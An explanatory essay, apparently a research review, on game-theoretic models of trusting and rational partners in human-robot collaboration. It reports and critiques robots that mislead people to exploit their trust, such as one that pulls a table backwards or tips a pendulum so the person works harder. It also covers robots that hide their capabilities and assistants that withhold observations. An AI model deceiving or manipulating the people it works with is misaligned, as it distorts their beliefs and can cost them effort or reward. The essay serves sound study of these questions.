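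A trusting person and a rational person with the same beliefs are certain to act the same way only if they also expect the same behaviour from each type for the rest of the task and break ties the same way. They can also act the same way while holding different beliefs, as they do under the uniform prior. The models therefore agree about behaviour more often than about beliefs. Under the uniform prior, an experimenter who recorded only who carried the plates could not tell a trusting person from a rational one, whatever the robot's cost.

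### When no robot gains by imitation

The two models agree most completely when no type of robot would benefit from being mistaken for another. Suppose each type takes its honest action, the one it would take under complete information, and the person responds to every action as a trusting person would. If no robot can do better by copying another type or taking some other unexpected action, its honest action is its best reply to this person. The person's likelihoods are also correct, because they assumed honest actions. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is also a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the person is both trusting and rational.

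Suppose everyone knows that the robot's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5. The lower-cost robot earns 3.2 by carrying two plates in each round and would earn 2.9 by bringing one and letting the person take over. It therefore has no reason to imitate the higher-cost robot, and a person who sees one plate can correctly infer that the robot has the higher cost. If the lower cost were 0.2, the lower-cost robot would earn more by bringing one plate, and the trusting person's interpretation would be wrong for some robots.

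The trusting model is also closer to the rational one when the person works with the same robot for fewer rounds. If the task has n rounds and the person does the rest of the carrying after seeing one plate, a robot does better by holding back when its θᵣ is above 1/(4n − 1). In a single round the threshold is 1/3, and there are no imitators because the person has no later action to influence. The threshold falls to 1/7 with two rounds and 1/39 with ten. In a ten-round task, about 32% of the robots that bring one plate are imitators under the uniform prior, and about 95% are under the Boltzmann prior.

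A robot can have a reason to imitate even when it shares a reward function with the person. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) proves that such a robot can do better by hiding its capabilities.

The two models can predict different behaviour even when each type acts differently. In *limit pricing*, an established firm charges less than the ordinary monopoly price to discourage a competitor from entering its market. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, point out that a rational competitor who knew the firm's costs would ignore its current prices, so the firm would gain nothing by lowering them. If the competitor doesn't know the costs, a low price can be a sign that they are low. In the equilibrium that Sobel describes, each type of firm charges a different price, and the competitor works out the firm's true costs. A trusting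 competitor would mistake the reduced price for an ordinary monopoly price and conclude that the firm's costs were lower than they are.

*Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Toxvaerd, 2010) finds two regimes in a limit-pricing model with several periods. In one, firms lower their prices to influence what the competitor infers about their costs. In the other, the only reasonable equilibrium has each type of firm charging its ordinary monopoly price from the start, which immediately reveals its costs. A trusting competitor and a rational one would therefore draw the same conclusions in the second regime. Which regime applies depends on features of the market such as the firms' costs, so a modeller may be able to check whether the two would agree before observing anyone's behaviour.

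Even when no robot gains by imitating another, the honest equilibrium may not be the only one. In many signalling games, all types can also settle on the same action because each expects an unfavourable response to anything else. A modeller who relies on the two models agreeing therefore has to assume that the players reach the honest equilibrium.

### When imitators are rare

If some robots gain by imitating, the trusting person's estimate can still be close to the rational one. Suppose 99 of every 100 robots that bring one plate are honest. The trusting person ignores the hundredth, so by the formula above their estimate is too high by 1% of the difference between the two groups' average costs.

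This argument holds only if honest robots behave the same way whether or not there are imitators, and often they have a reason not to. In the standard example of a signalling game, workers use education to show employers how able they are, and education is easier for able workers. An able worker may study more than they otherwise would so that an employer doesn't mistake them for a less able one. Sobel shows that, in the equilibrium economists usually select, the amount of extra study depends on which types of worker are possible but not on how common they are. Able workers would do the same extra study even if only one worker in a million were less able, though they would do none if there were no less able workers at all. A trusting employer who ignored the less able workers because they are rare would misread nearly everyone's education.

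Sobel calls this property of the equilibrium unreasonable and suggests that, with only two types, it may be more plausible for everyone to choose the same education when the less able type is very rare. The employer's belief then stays at the prior, which is almost correct.

In the plate game, an honest robot with θᵣ between 1/3 and 1 already gets the person's help by bringing one plate, as long as the person takes over. It has no reason to give up reward to send a clearer signal, so the simple calculation works. The calculation would fail if the person had become suspicious enough to stop helping and an honest robot could regain their help by giving up more reward.

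### When the person would do the same anyway

The two models predict different behaviour only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the person switches actions. In the plate game, that threshold is 1/3. Both estimates are above it under the uniform prior, but under the Boltzmann prior the trusting estimate is above it and the rational one is below.

A fairly small change to the Boltzmann prior would make the models agree again. Replacing the 0.1 in the density with a larger number makes high costs more likely. At about 0.2, the rational person's estimate after one plate reaches 1/3, and above that the rational person takes over too. About three in five of the robots that bring one plate are then imitators. The rational person knows this and still takes over, so the models can predict the same behaviour even when most of the robots that the trusting person takes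 at face value are misleading them.

The same thing can happen when the robot is the one drawing conclusions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes without knowing which one the person wants. The first block fits both shapes equally well, so the robot learns nothing from it. The robot then adds a block, and the person places the next one at the side. This is the only useful move for the first shape, but for the second, placing the block on top would have been just as good.

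A literal robot assumes that the person chooses moves as if working alone. It therefore treats the sideways move as certain if the person wants the first shape and as having a probability of one half if they want the second. If its prior probability for the first shape is b, its new belief is

2b / (1 + b)

A strategic robot infers that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made this clear by placing the block on top. The two robots hold different beliefs for every b between 0 and 1. But the robot only has to choose which shape to continue, so the difference matters only if the literal robot's belief in the first shape stays below one half, which happens when b is below 1/3. For example, that belief rises to 0.57 when b is 0.4, so the literal robot continues the right shape, but it reaches only 0.33 when b is 0.2, so the robot completes the wrong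 one.

In this task, the strategic reader learns more from an action than the naive one does. The person building the shape benefits if the robot understands them, so a strategic robot is right to look for extra meaning in their choice. In the plate game, the strategic reader learns less from a single plate than the naive one does, because a robot whose parameter is between 1/7 and 1/3 benefits if the person misunderstands it.

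The two models are also more likely to predict the same behaviour when the person has few possible responses. The person at the table can only take over or not, so a small difference in belief often won't change what they do. If they could adjust their effort continuously, for example by pushing a heavy table a little harder as their estimate of θᵣ rose, almost any difference in belief would change what they did.

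### Which equilibrium do the players follow?

A weakness of the plate example is that its results depend on which equilibrium the players follow. Because carrying at the same time is penalised, each player's best reply is to carry only if they expect the other to stay seated. Several arrangements are therefore stable, even when the person knows θᵣ. The rewards below follow from the game's rules with θᵣ = 0.2 and θₕ = 0.25.

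| Who carries two plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in both rounds | 2.4 | 4 |
| Each in one round | 3.2 | 3 |
| Person in both rounds | 4 | 2 |

Losey and Sadigh assume the first arrangement when both costs are below 1/3. If the players instead had a fixed habit of taking turns, starting with the robot, the person would carry in the second round whatever they believed about θᵣ. The robot would then do better by bringing two plates, which would earn it 3.2, than by bringing one, which would earn it 2.8. The trusting and rational models would predict exactly the same behaviour, and both players would earn more than when the robot misleads the person, which gives the robot 2.8 and the person 2.

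The person's decision to take over also depends on what they expect the robot to do. If the person left the second round to a robot with θᵣ between 1/3 and 1, it would bring one more plate, giving the person a reward of 1, the same as taking over. The trusting person is therefore indifferent, and would prefer to stay seated if carrying plates themselves reduced their reward slightly more. The rational person has even more reason to leave the work to the robot, because an imitator would bring two more plates. Taking over is clearly the best choice for either person only if they expect the robot to stop carrying.

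The rational model has a second equilibrium under the uniform prior, in which the person takes over after seeing no plates but not after seeing one. A robot that brings nothing in the first round then earns 2, which is more than 4 − 8θᵣ if θᵣ is above 1/4. Robots with θᵣ above 1/4 therefore bring nothing, those below bring two plates, and none bring one. Neither the person nor any robot can gain by changing strategy alone. The robot with θᵣ = 0.2 now does all the carrying, and the person earns 4 instead of 2. So the rational model allows both outcomes with the same prior and rewards, and in the second, trust does reduce the person's reward.

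Since no robot brings one plate in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what the person should believe if one does. Sobel gives this freedom as a general reason why signalling games have so many equilibria. A common way to rule some out is to attribute an unexpected action to the type that would need the least encouragement to try it. Here that is the robot at 1/4, which needs a smaller chance of a takeover than any other type to make bringing one plate worthwhile. Its cost is below 1/3, so the person would have no reason to take over, and the equilibrium is not ruled out.

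This second equilibrium also supports Losey and Sadigh's prediction under the Boltzmann prior, where their argument is incomplete. They calculate the rational person's estimate by assuming that every robot between 1/7 and 1 brings one plate. But the imitators would bring one plate only if the person then took over, and the estimate is too low for that. In the second equilibrium no robot has to imitate, and the robot at 0.2 brings two plates in each round, as in their results.

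Losey and Sadigh leave out the possibility that the person and the robot follow different equilibria, but other researchers have made it part of the robot's planning problem. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot and two people who cross paths and have to choose on which side to pass each other. Everyone's objective is known, but there are several equilibria, or stable ways to pass, and everyone can do very badly by their own objectives if they follow different ones. The robot watches how the people move, infers which equilibrium they have settled on, and follows it. In simulations, this made the robot's predictions more accurate and helped everyone do better by their own objectives.

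In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose that people choose between equilibria according to social norms and their own personalities. They tested a robot that used both to infer the equilibrium while it and a simulated person picked up and placed objects close together. The simulated person could be defensive, selfish or norm-following. With this method, the robot had less than half as many collisions as with the best alternative, and the task took less time.

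In both studies the robot does the inferring, but a person at the table faces the same problem and cannot see what the robot expects of them. If they assume that the robot will carry things and it arrives with nothing, they will conclude that θᵣ is above 1. But the robot may have a cost of 0.2 and have expected the person to go first.

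## Is it enough that the person and the robot want the same thing?

In the plate game, the trusting person loses reward because the robot would rather have them do the carrying. Losey and Sadigh conclude that a robot can exploit trust if its objective differs from the person's. Trust may still be unsafe when the two share an objective, because a robot may have reasons to leave someone with a false belief other than gaining at their expense.

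Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey study teams with a shared objective in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*. The person and the robot receive the same reward and both know how it is calculated, so the robot has no hidden objective. However, the person doesn't know how capable the robot is. In the main example, a person and a robot arm build a tower of blocks. The arm is either *capable*, and can pick up any block, or *confused*, and can pick up only the small ones nearby.

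The earlier models still apply, with the robot's capability as its type, and a trusting person takes the likelihoods from complete-information play. But the results don't apply directly to robots with hidden objectives, because a person who doesn't know what a robot is trying to achieve can't be sure they share its goal.

### One reward for the whole team

A shared reward makes the Bayesian game easier to solve, because a single calculation can choose the actions of the person and of every type of robot together. If x is the current situation and b is the person's belief, the most reward the team can expect from that point is

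V(x, b) = r(x) + max Σ b(θᵢ) × V(xᵢ′, bᵢ′)

where r(x) is the reward in the present situation, b(θᵢ) is the probability of type i, and xᵢ′ and bᵢ′ are the next situation and belief if the robot is of that type. The sum runs over the types. The maximum is over one action for the person and one for each type of robot. The person gets only one because they have to act before they know which type they are working with.

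The equation needs a rule for turning b into b′, and Sagheb and colleagues allow several. In a full Bayesian equilibrium, that rule has to match what the robots actually do. Sagheb and colleagues call a person "rational" if they take the best action for their current belief, even if that belief came from a much cruder rule. This definition affects their best-known example.

### Two types of robot, one movement

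In the example, the team is a point on a line from 0 to 2. It earns 1 for finishing at the near block, at 0, and 2 for finishing at the far block, at 2. At each step the person can move the team 0.2 in either direction or do nothing, while the robot moves it 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a confused one can only push left. The team starts at 0.6 and has five steps, and the person thinks the robot is capable with probability 0.2.

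If the person knew that the robot was capable, both would push right, cover 0.3 a step and reach the far block. With a confused robot, the person would gain only 0.1 a step by pushing right and would finish at 1.1, so both should go left. In the solution that Sagheb and colleagues report, both types of robot push left at every step and the team collects 1, even though it seems useful for the robot to show which type it is.

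They call a robot *opaque* if the person ends with the same belief whichever type the robot is, and *transparent* if the person ends with different beliefs. The robot at 0.6 is *fully opaque*, because both types push left whatever the person does. If the team starts at 1.0, the robot is only *rationally opaque*. Both types push left as long as the person acts optimally, but if the person moves right, the capable robot also pushes right to reach the far block, which reveals that it is capable.

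An opaque robot doesn't always leave the person uncertain. The comparison below of how different people would interpret the movement to the left follows from the rules of Sagheb and colleagues' game, though they don't make the comparison themselves.

| Who is watching | What they expect of a capable robot | Belief that it is capable, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the robot's true policy | It pushes left, like a confused one | 0.2 |
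| A trusting person | It pushes right | 0 |
| The simulated learner in the example | Pushing left counts against capability | 0 |

For the person who knows the policy, both likelihoods are 1, so the prior doesn't change. The trusting person expects a capable robot to head for the far block, as it would with a partner who knew its type. They therefore assign zero likelihood to a capable robot pushing left, and one step convinces them that the robot is confused. The simulated learner reaches the same conclusion without working out what a capable robot would do. If the robot is capable, the trusting person and the simulated learner are both certain of something false, even though they share the robot's goal.

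The false belief does not lower their payoff here. As long as the robot pushes left, the person cannot reach the far block alone, so going left is the best reply whether they think the robot has a 20% chance of being capable or no chance. All three people do the same thing and earn 1, despite their different beliefs.

### A better plan for a faster learner

The team could do better, though, if the person learned faster. Suppose the person and the capable robot both push right on the first step. A confused robot can't push right, so one push right proves that the robot is capable. The team is then at 0.9 and has time to reach the far block. If the robot is confused, the team is at 0.7 and still has time to turn back and reach the near one. The expected reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for always going left. With either type of robot, the team earns as much as it could if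 the person knew the type from the start, so no plan can do better.

Opacity is therefore optimal in the published example only because the simulated person learns slowly. If a person's belief moves in fixed steps of 0.2, seeing the robot push right raises it only from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.4, turning back for a guaranteed reward of 1 still looks better to them than carrying on, so the robot gains nothing by revealing itself. According to the value equation, the capable robot should reveal itself once the steps are larger than about 0.35.

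A small change to the game makes opacity optimal even when the person learns perfectly. Suppose the team starts at 1.1 and has four steps. To reach the near block, the person and the robot must both push left every time. To reach the far one, the person must not push left at all, so the person has to commit on the first step, before seeing what the robot does. Going left earns 1, while going for the far block earns 2 if the robot is capable and 0 if it isn't, or 0.4 on average, so the person should go left. If a capable robot then pushed right to show its ability, the team could no longer reach the near block. The robot should therefore push left too, even though a trusting person will wrongly conclude that it is confused.

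This is a clearer counterexample to the idea that shared goals make trust accurate. The robot leaves the person's belief uncorrected only because it has something more useful to do. It isn't trying to mislead anyone, or hiding its type to make the person work harder.

### When the false belief matters later

The error can reduce what the pair earn if they work together again. Suppose they next play the original game, starting at 0.6 with five steps. A person who still thinks the robot might be capable can push right first, find out that it is, and earn 2. A person who is certain the robot is confused pushes left, which puts the far block out of reach.

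Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) build this concern into the robot's plan in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They observe that people often have an inaccurate model of what a robot can do, and revise it only partly as they work with it. Their robot chooses between actions that reveal its capabilities and the best action given what the person currently knows. In an experiment with people, teams performed significantly better with this robot than with robots that assumed people would adapt completely.

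If the four-step game is repeated, a capable robot could push right in the first game and forfeit the reward of 1. The person would then know its type, and the team would earn 2 in every later game instead of 1. Over two games the total reward is the same either way, and over three or more the robot should reveal its type. A designer who gives the robot a planning horizon of one game will therefore get an opaque robot, even if it will work with the same person for years.

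### How often is opacity optimal?

In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues counted how often opacity was optimal across a grid of starting positions and priors. They used the same line, except that the person moved only 0.1 at a time, and varied the length of the interaction from 5 to 15 steps. They also simulated a robot arm at a table with three goals, where the farther goals were worth more and a confused arm could only move down or to the left. In both settings, opacity was optimal for a smaller share of starting points as the interaction got longer.

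They explain this as a trade-off between communicating and finishing the task. A robot that uses some of its steps to show its type has fewer left for the job, which matters most when it has few to begin with. On the line, the result is also partly due to distance. If both partners move 0.1 per step, the team covers at most 1.0 in five steps. A team that starts in the left half can't reach the far block even with a capable robot, so both types go left and the person doesn't need to know which one they have. With ten steps, a team with a capable robot can reach the far block from any starting position. Some of the opacity in the shortest games therefore comes from cases in which the robot's type makes no difference.

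How the person learns also mattered. The *fixed-step learner* raises or lowers the probability of a type by the same amount after each informative action. One push to the right proves that the robot is capable, but at a step of 0.1, someone who starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is capable has to see eight pushes before they are certain. Sagheb and colleagues tried steps from 0.1 to 0.9, and opacity was optimal less often as the steps got larger. If the person never learns, transparency has no benefit.

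Their *forgetful learner* takes one such step after seeing the robot act, then returns to the prior before the next action, so evidence never accumulates. With a prior of 0.2 and a step of 0.3, the person's belief can't rise above 0.5 however many times the robot demonstrates its ability. They tested steps of 0.3 and 0.7, and opacity was again optimal more often with the smaller step.

The third kind of learner was an ideal Bayesian who knows the robot's policy and identifies its type as soon as the two types act differently. Even with this learner, opaque behaviour was sometimes optimal in short interactions, and less often in longer ones. So optimal opacity doesn't require slow learning in general, although it does in the five-step example. The step sizes are assumptions, not estimates of how quickly real people learn from a robot.

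### Hiding information to help

A robot that shares the person's reward may also limit what the person can see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that has the same reward function as the person but has to learn what it is. Each may see things the other doesn't. They define an action as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the person more information. They prove that in some games the best assistant has to take such actions, even when the person plays optimally.

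Removing information can also convey information. Suppose an assistant knows that one of two spare parts won't fit, and it can only blank out a price. If it blanks out the price of the wrong part, a person who knows it does this can't see that price but learns which part to avoid. Emmons and colleagues show that anyone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, so the interference makes them less certain but doesn't mislead them.

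Someone who "observes naively", in their terms, takes each observation at face value, as if the assistant had not interfered. This person looks at the blank label and sees only that a price is missing. The trusting person makes a similar mistake, since both interpret what they see as though nobody had chosen it with them in mind. Here the naive person misses a message meant to help them, whereas the trusting person in the block game draws a false conclusion from an action that wasn't meant as a message.

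Emmons and colleagues also find that the person's limits can give the assistant reasons to interfere. If someone makes more mistakes when they have complete information, the assistant may hide some of it to make the decision easier. If someone considers only the immediate result when choosing, the assistant may need to hide something to learn what they prefer. The second reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences.

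### Opaque robots with real people

Sagheb and colleagues tested opaque robots in two studies with 43 participants in total. In both, the opaque robot maximized the team's score, while the transparent robot received an extra reward in its calculations for actions that revealed its type. They chose tasks in which the value equation favoured opacity, so they were testing whether real people would respond well enough for the predicted advantage to appear.

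For the online study, Sagheb and colleagues recruited 44 people and analysed data from the 30 who passed a test of the instructions and completed the survey. Each participant shared control of a simulated car with a robot to pass another vehicle, turn or park. At each of three steps, the person chose an action from a menu, the robot chose one at the same time, and the car followed the sum of the two actions. Everyone completed each task with a capable and a confused robot of each kind, for 12 drives per person.

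Teams scored higher with the opaque robot overall (t(179) = 2.62, p < .05), in the passing task (t(59) = 2.37, p < .05), and in the turning task (t(59) = 3.33, p < .05), but the difference in parking was not significant. On a seven-point scale, people showed no clear preference for either robot (t(179) = 1.06, p = .29), and most individuals rated the two about equally. The 179 degrees of freedom mean that the test treated 180 pairs of drives as independent, although 30 participants contributed six pairs each. The p-values may therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

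In the second study, 13 people each built eight towers of six blocks with a real robot arm. The person placed a block and the robot placed one on top. A matching pair earned five times as much as using a taller block, and a mismatched pair lost the same amount. Participants received a $10 gift card, plus 50 cents for each tower that scored above a set threshold. Again, they scored higher with the opaque robot (p < .001) and had no clear preference (t(51) = 0.48, p = .63). Their scores did not change significantly between the first four towers and the last four with either robot.

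After each tower, participants guessed whether the robot was capable or confused. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent robot and 48% with the opaque one, which is about chance. This confirms that the opaque robot hid its type, but it doesn't show whether participants were trusting or rational. A trusting person who saw only small blocks would answer "confused" every time and be right in half the trials, because half the robots were confused. A rational person would have no evidence either way and would also be right about half the time. The share of people who answered "confused" would distinguish the two, but the published result gives only the share who were correct.

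The opaque robot's predictability, rather than its secrecy, could explain the higher scores, as Sagheb and colleagues suggest. The robot chose the same blocks whichever type it was, so people could match its choices without knowing anything about its abilities. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling half the participants the opaque robot's type and comparing the two groups' scores.

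Neither study included more than two types of robot or long interactions, in which transparency works better in the simulations. Participants also never had to rely on their beliefs about a robot in a later task with it, so a false belief about its abilities could not put them at a disadvantage.

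## What happened when a robot planned for trusting people?

Losey and Sadigh first tested the trusting model on simulated people who learn exactly as it assumes, then had ten volunteers balance a pendulum with a robot whose behaviour imitated what the model recommends. The simulation shows what a robot should do if its partner is trusting. The study had no way to tell a trusting volunteer from a rational one, so it doesn't establish whether real partners are trusting.

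### Two partners and a table

In the simulation, a person and a robot push a table along a straight line towards a goal one metre away. They have ten seconds, and each chooses a force every half second. Both lose reward if the table ends up away from the goal or still moving, and each loses reward for their own effort:

Robot's reward = −(final distance² + final speed²) − θᵣ × robot's effort

Person's reward = −(final distance² + final speed²) − θₕ × person's effort

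The game is *linear-quadratic*, which means that the table's motion depends linearly on the forces and the rewards depend on squared terms. As a result, the game has a single, easily computed equilibrium when the players have complete information, so it is clear which equilibrium they follow, unlike with the plates.

The robot's θᵣ averaged 5 and the person's θₕ averaged 1, but the person initially guessed that θᵣ was about 0.1, roughly fifty times too low. Losey and Sadigh deliberately studied someone who expects far more help than the robot's objective favors.

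After each push, the person revises this guess, written θ̂, by the gradient descent described earlier. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, write the rule as

new θ̂ = θ̂ − η × gradient of ½(uᵣ − uᵣᴺ(θ̂))²

where uᵣ is the force the person saw, uᵣᴺ(θ̂) is the force they expected, and η (eta) is the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that increases the mismatch, so the minus sign moves the guess the other way. Losey and Sadigh print a plus sign, which would make the mismatch worse, but they call the rule gradient descent, so this is presumably a slip. They also leave the difference unsquared. In the squared version, a bigger surprise moves the guess further.

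Losey and Sadigh paired this person with the conservative and optimistic robots described earlier and with a trust-planning robot, which predicted how each push would change the person's guess.

### Why pull the table away from the goal?

The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed towards the goal. The trust-planning robot started by pulling the table the wrong way.

The person expects a robot that dislikes effort to push gently, and one that dislikes it intensely to barely push at all. No robot would pull the table backwards in complete-information play. A backward pull therefore surprises the person more than even the gentlest push could, and they can reduce the surprise only by raising θ̂.

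A simplified version of the game shows the size of the effect. Suppose θₕ is 1, the table is a metre from the goal, and only one push can still move it. The robot's equilibrium force is then 1/(1.5θᵣ + 0.5), which is 1.54 newtons when θᵣ is 0.1 and 0.125 when it is 5. The table below shows how much one observation raises the guess under the squared rule, in multiples of η, if θᵣ is really 5.

| Current guess θ̂ | Force the person expects | Robot pushes honestly (0.125) | Robot does nothing | Robot pulls away (0.5) |
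|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

When the guess is very wrong, honest pushing corrects it nearly as fast as pulling away does. Once the guess reaches 1, pulling away moves it more than twice as far as an honest push. When the guess is 5, which is correct, an honest push doesn't change it, but pulling away still raises it above the true value. The gradient learner keeps adjusting its single estimate where an exact Bayesian with no allowance for noise would be unable to update.

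In the full ten-second game, a higher guess makes the person push harder for the rest of the task, which makes up for the distance the robot lost by moving the table away from the goal. The robot also needs to move the table away less when the person learns quickly. Losey and Sadigh found that the share of the robot's effort that went into this fell as the learning rate rose.

### Why both partners did better

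The trust-planning robot used more total force than either of the others, but it had the lowest cost at every learning rate in the simulation because the person soon took over and the table finished closest to the goal. With the other two robots, the person kept expecting help that didn't come, and the table finished farther from the goal. The person also loses reward for this final error, so their cost was lower with the trust-planning robot too.

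The person's guess started near 0.1 and the true value was around 5, so the guess was mostly becoming more accurate as it rose, even though Losey and Sadigh say that the robot misled the person. The person benefited because the robot corrected a serious mistake, though in an odd and exaggerated way. Someone who started with the right value would probably have been worse off, because they would have pushed harder than they needed to.

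The robot could still have had a reason to pull. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a player who knows its own objective can do strictly better by influencing what the others learn than if everyone had full information. The result includes cases where the others start with a correct estimate. The person with the table benefited, but the proof covers only the informed player's outcome, so it doesn't show that others will benefit in general.

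The same planning method can also leave an error uncorrected. In another of Li and colleagues' simulations, a person and a robot carry a table, and only the person knows the desired angle. When the table started at 35° and the person wanted 63°, correcting the robot's belief was worth the effort. When they wanted 17°, they saved that effort and concentrated on the task, so the robot learned more slowly than it would have from a person who ignored its learning.

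The results for the pushed table all come from simulated people who used the learning rule the robot expected. The robot's advantage can vanish with people who don't learn. Losey and Sadigh also did not simulate a rational partner who would have asked why anyone would pull a table backwards.

### Ten people and a pendulum

For the user study, Losey and Sadigh recruited ten volunteers aged 18 to 29. Each used a keyboard to move a simulated cart from side to side and keep a pole upright on it, a task known as balancing an inverted pendulum. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. After practising alone, each volunteer did five trials with a conservative robot and five with a "trust" robot. Half started with the trust robot.

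The conservative robot always pushed to straighten the pole. The trust robot pushed the opposite way at the start of the task, to tip the pole over and get the person to take control. The person wanted the pole upright, and the robot's objective rewarded that too, but it also rewarded keeping the person involved.

| Measure | Conservative robot | Trust robot | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time upright | Longer | Shorter | t(9) = 3.1, p < .05 |
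| Share of time the person was steering | Lower | Higher | t(9) = 4.8, p < .001 |
| "I understood the robot's objective" (1–7) | 5.45 | 5.05 | t(19) = 0.9, p = .38 |
| "The robot shared my goal" (1–7) | 5.60 | 3.45 | t(19) = 4.5, p < .01 |
| "I adapted to the robot" (1–7) | 3.75 | 5.10 | t(19) = 3.0, p < .01 |

The wording in the table is a paraphrase, and each survey row combines two questions, one phrased negatively. People steered more with the trust robot, as Losey and Sadigh had predicted, but task performance was worse, unlike in the table simulation.

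### More effort, with or without a false belief

The trust robot in this study followed a fixed rule and did no planning. The rule was inspired by the model but did not depend on what the person believed. An unbalanced pole also needs more steering than a balanced one, so a person would have steered more whether they thought the robot was hostile, thought it was broken, or had no opinion about it.

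Research on rehabilitation robots offers an explanation that doesn't require people to reason about the robot's objective. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines *slacking* as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when a movement has little error. On this account, people eased off with the conservative robot because it kept the error small, and didn't ease off with the trust robot because it made the error large. Trainers also enlarge errors on purpose. In *Effect of Error Augmentation on Brain Activation and Motor Learning*, one group practised a walking-like movement while a robot pushed them further off course in proportion to their error, and another group practised against random disturbances. Neither method depends on what the learner believes about the robot's objective.

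The two robots differed in how hard they made the task as well as in any message they sent, so the difference in steering can't be credited to the message. To separate the two, Losey and Sadigh would have needed another comparison, such as a robot that tipped the pole just as often but for a reason the person already knew. They also had no robot that planned for a rational person.

Ten people is a small sample, although the effect on effort was large relative to the variation between them. Their age is a bigger limitation than their number, since nobody was over 29 and the main use Losey and Sadigh propose is rehabilitation.

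### What people said about the robot

Only the survey measures belief. The fall from 5.60 to 3.45 suggests that people who saw the robot tip the pole came to doubt that it wanted the pole upright, which is what a trusting person should conclude.

As in the driving study of opaque robots, the tests treated each person's answers as independent. Here, ten people gave two answers each. In the worst case, where each person's second answer repeats the first, the t value for a shared goal drops from 4.5 to about 3.1 on 9 degrees of freedom, which is still significant. The t value for adaptation drops from 3.0 to about 2.1, which is no longer significant.

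The wording of the questions is a larger difficulty. One of the two items about goals was "The robot had a different objective than I did", which was partly true because this robot also earned reward for the person's involvement. Someone who fully understood the robot would agree both that it wanted the pole upright and that its objective differed from theirs. With the second answer reverse-scored, their combined score would be near the middle of the scale, and the trust robot's average of 3.45 is not far below the midpoint of 4. A group of people who had all worked out the robot's strategy could therefore produce an average similar to that of a group split between people who were fooled and people who were unsure.

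Losey and Sadigh also point out that people felt they understood both robots about equally well, and conclude that the trust robot had misled them without their noticing. But the study had only ten participants, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there was none.

### How to tell a trusting person from a rational one

The plate task would allow a better experiment, because an experimenter can show everyone the same action and ask what they believe before they do any work. Each participant would learn that carrying is only a small burden for three in four robots, then watch a recording of a robot bringing one plate. Only the description of the robot would vary.

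- The first group hears that the robot behaves as if its partner already knew its carrying cost.
- The second group hears that the robot takes into account what its partner will conclude.
- The third group hears nothing about how the robot plans.

With the likelihoods used earlier, the first group should put the probability of a high carrying cost at 0.75 and the second at 0.5. If the third group's estimates match the first group's, people are trusting by default, and if they match the second's, people allow for strategy without prompting. If the first two groups agree, the participants haven't used the descriptions, and the third group's answers can't be interpreted. Participants should also judge a robot that brings two plates, to identify people who merely update too little.

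If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.25, about 17 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25, such as 0.75 versus 0.5. Detecting half that difference with the same probability would take about 64 people per group.

Two studies have already used parts of this design. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) showed paths to 317 people and asked them to identify the true destinations and rate their confidence. It told some participants about the deceptive purpose in advance and told the others only afterwards. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), observers predicted where an agent was heading, and paths planned to deceive produced ten times as many wrong predictions as an ordinary path. Watching a path takes no physical effort, so neither study has the pendulum's problem. But a warning about deception tells people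 more than a neutral description of how a robot plans, so these studies don't settle what people assume when they are told nothing.

In the pendulum task, only the explanation given to participants would need to change. Everyone would face the same push at the same moment, but half would hear that it came from the robot and half that it came from a gust of simulated wind. Any difference in steering between the groups would then come from what they believed about the source of the push.

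### Later experiments with people

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built a robot that plans around people's learning to make their beliefs more accurate. People steered a robot arm with hand gestures while the software made the arm drift to one side. The researchers fitted a neural network to recordings of 12 people getting used to the arm, rather than assuming a learning rule, and then used the network to plan the robot's corrections.

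In the main study, with ten other people, the robot at first exaggerated the drift so they would notice it sooner. Their commands were closer to the best possible ones than when they learned without its help (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = .001). The exaggeration resembles the backward pull on the table, but this robot earned reward for bringing the person's beliefs closer to the truth. As in the pendulum study, one weakness is that Tian and colleagues judged what people had learned mainly from how they steered.

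Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car while an automated one repeatedly merged in front of them. One version of the automated car was predictable and accommodating, another kept drivers unsure whether it would give way, and a third switched between the two. Uncertainty made people yield more, but it also made them trust the car less to behave safely. Their median trust ratings on a seven-point scale were 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the one that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. These ratings measure trust in the everyday sense, and someone can give a car a low rating while still taking each of its movements at face value.

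The influence may not last either. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that people adapt to a robot that uses the same tactic every time. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots instead use their influence to learn what people want, by steering them into situations where people's own actions reveal it.

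### Misleading people for their own good

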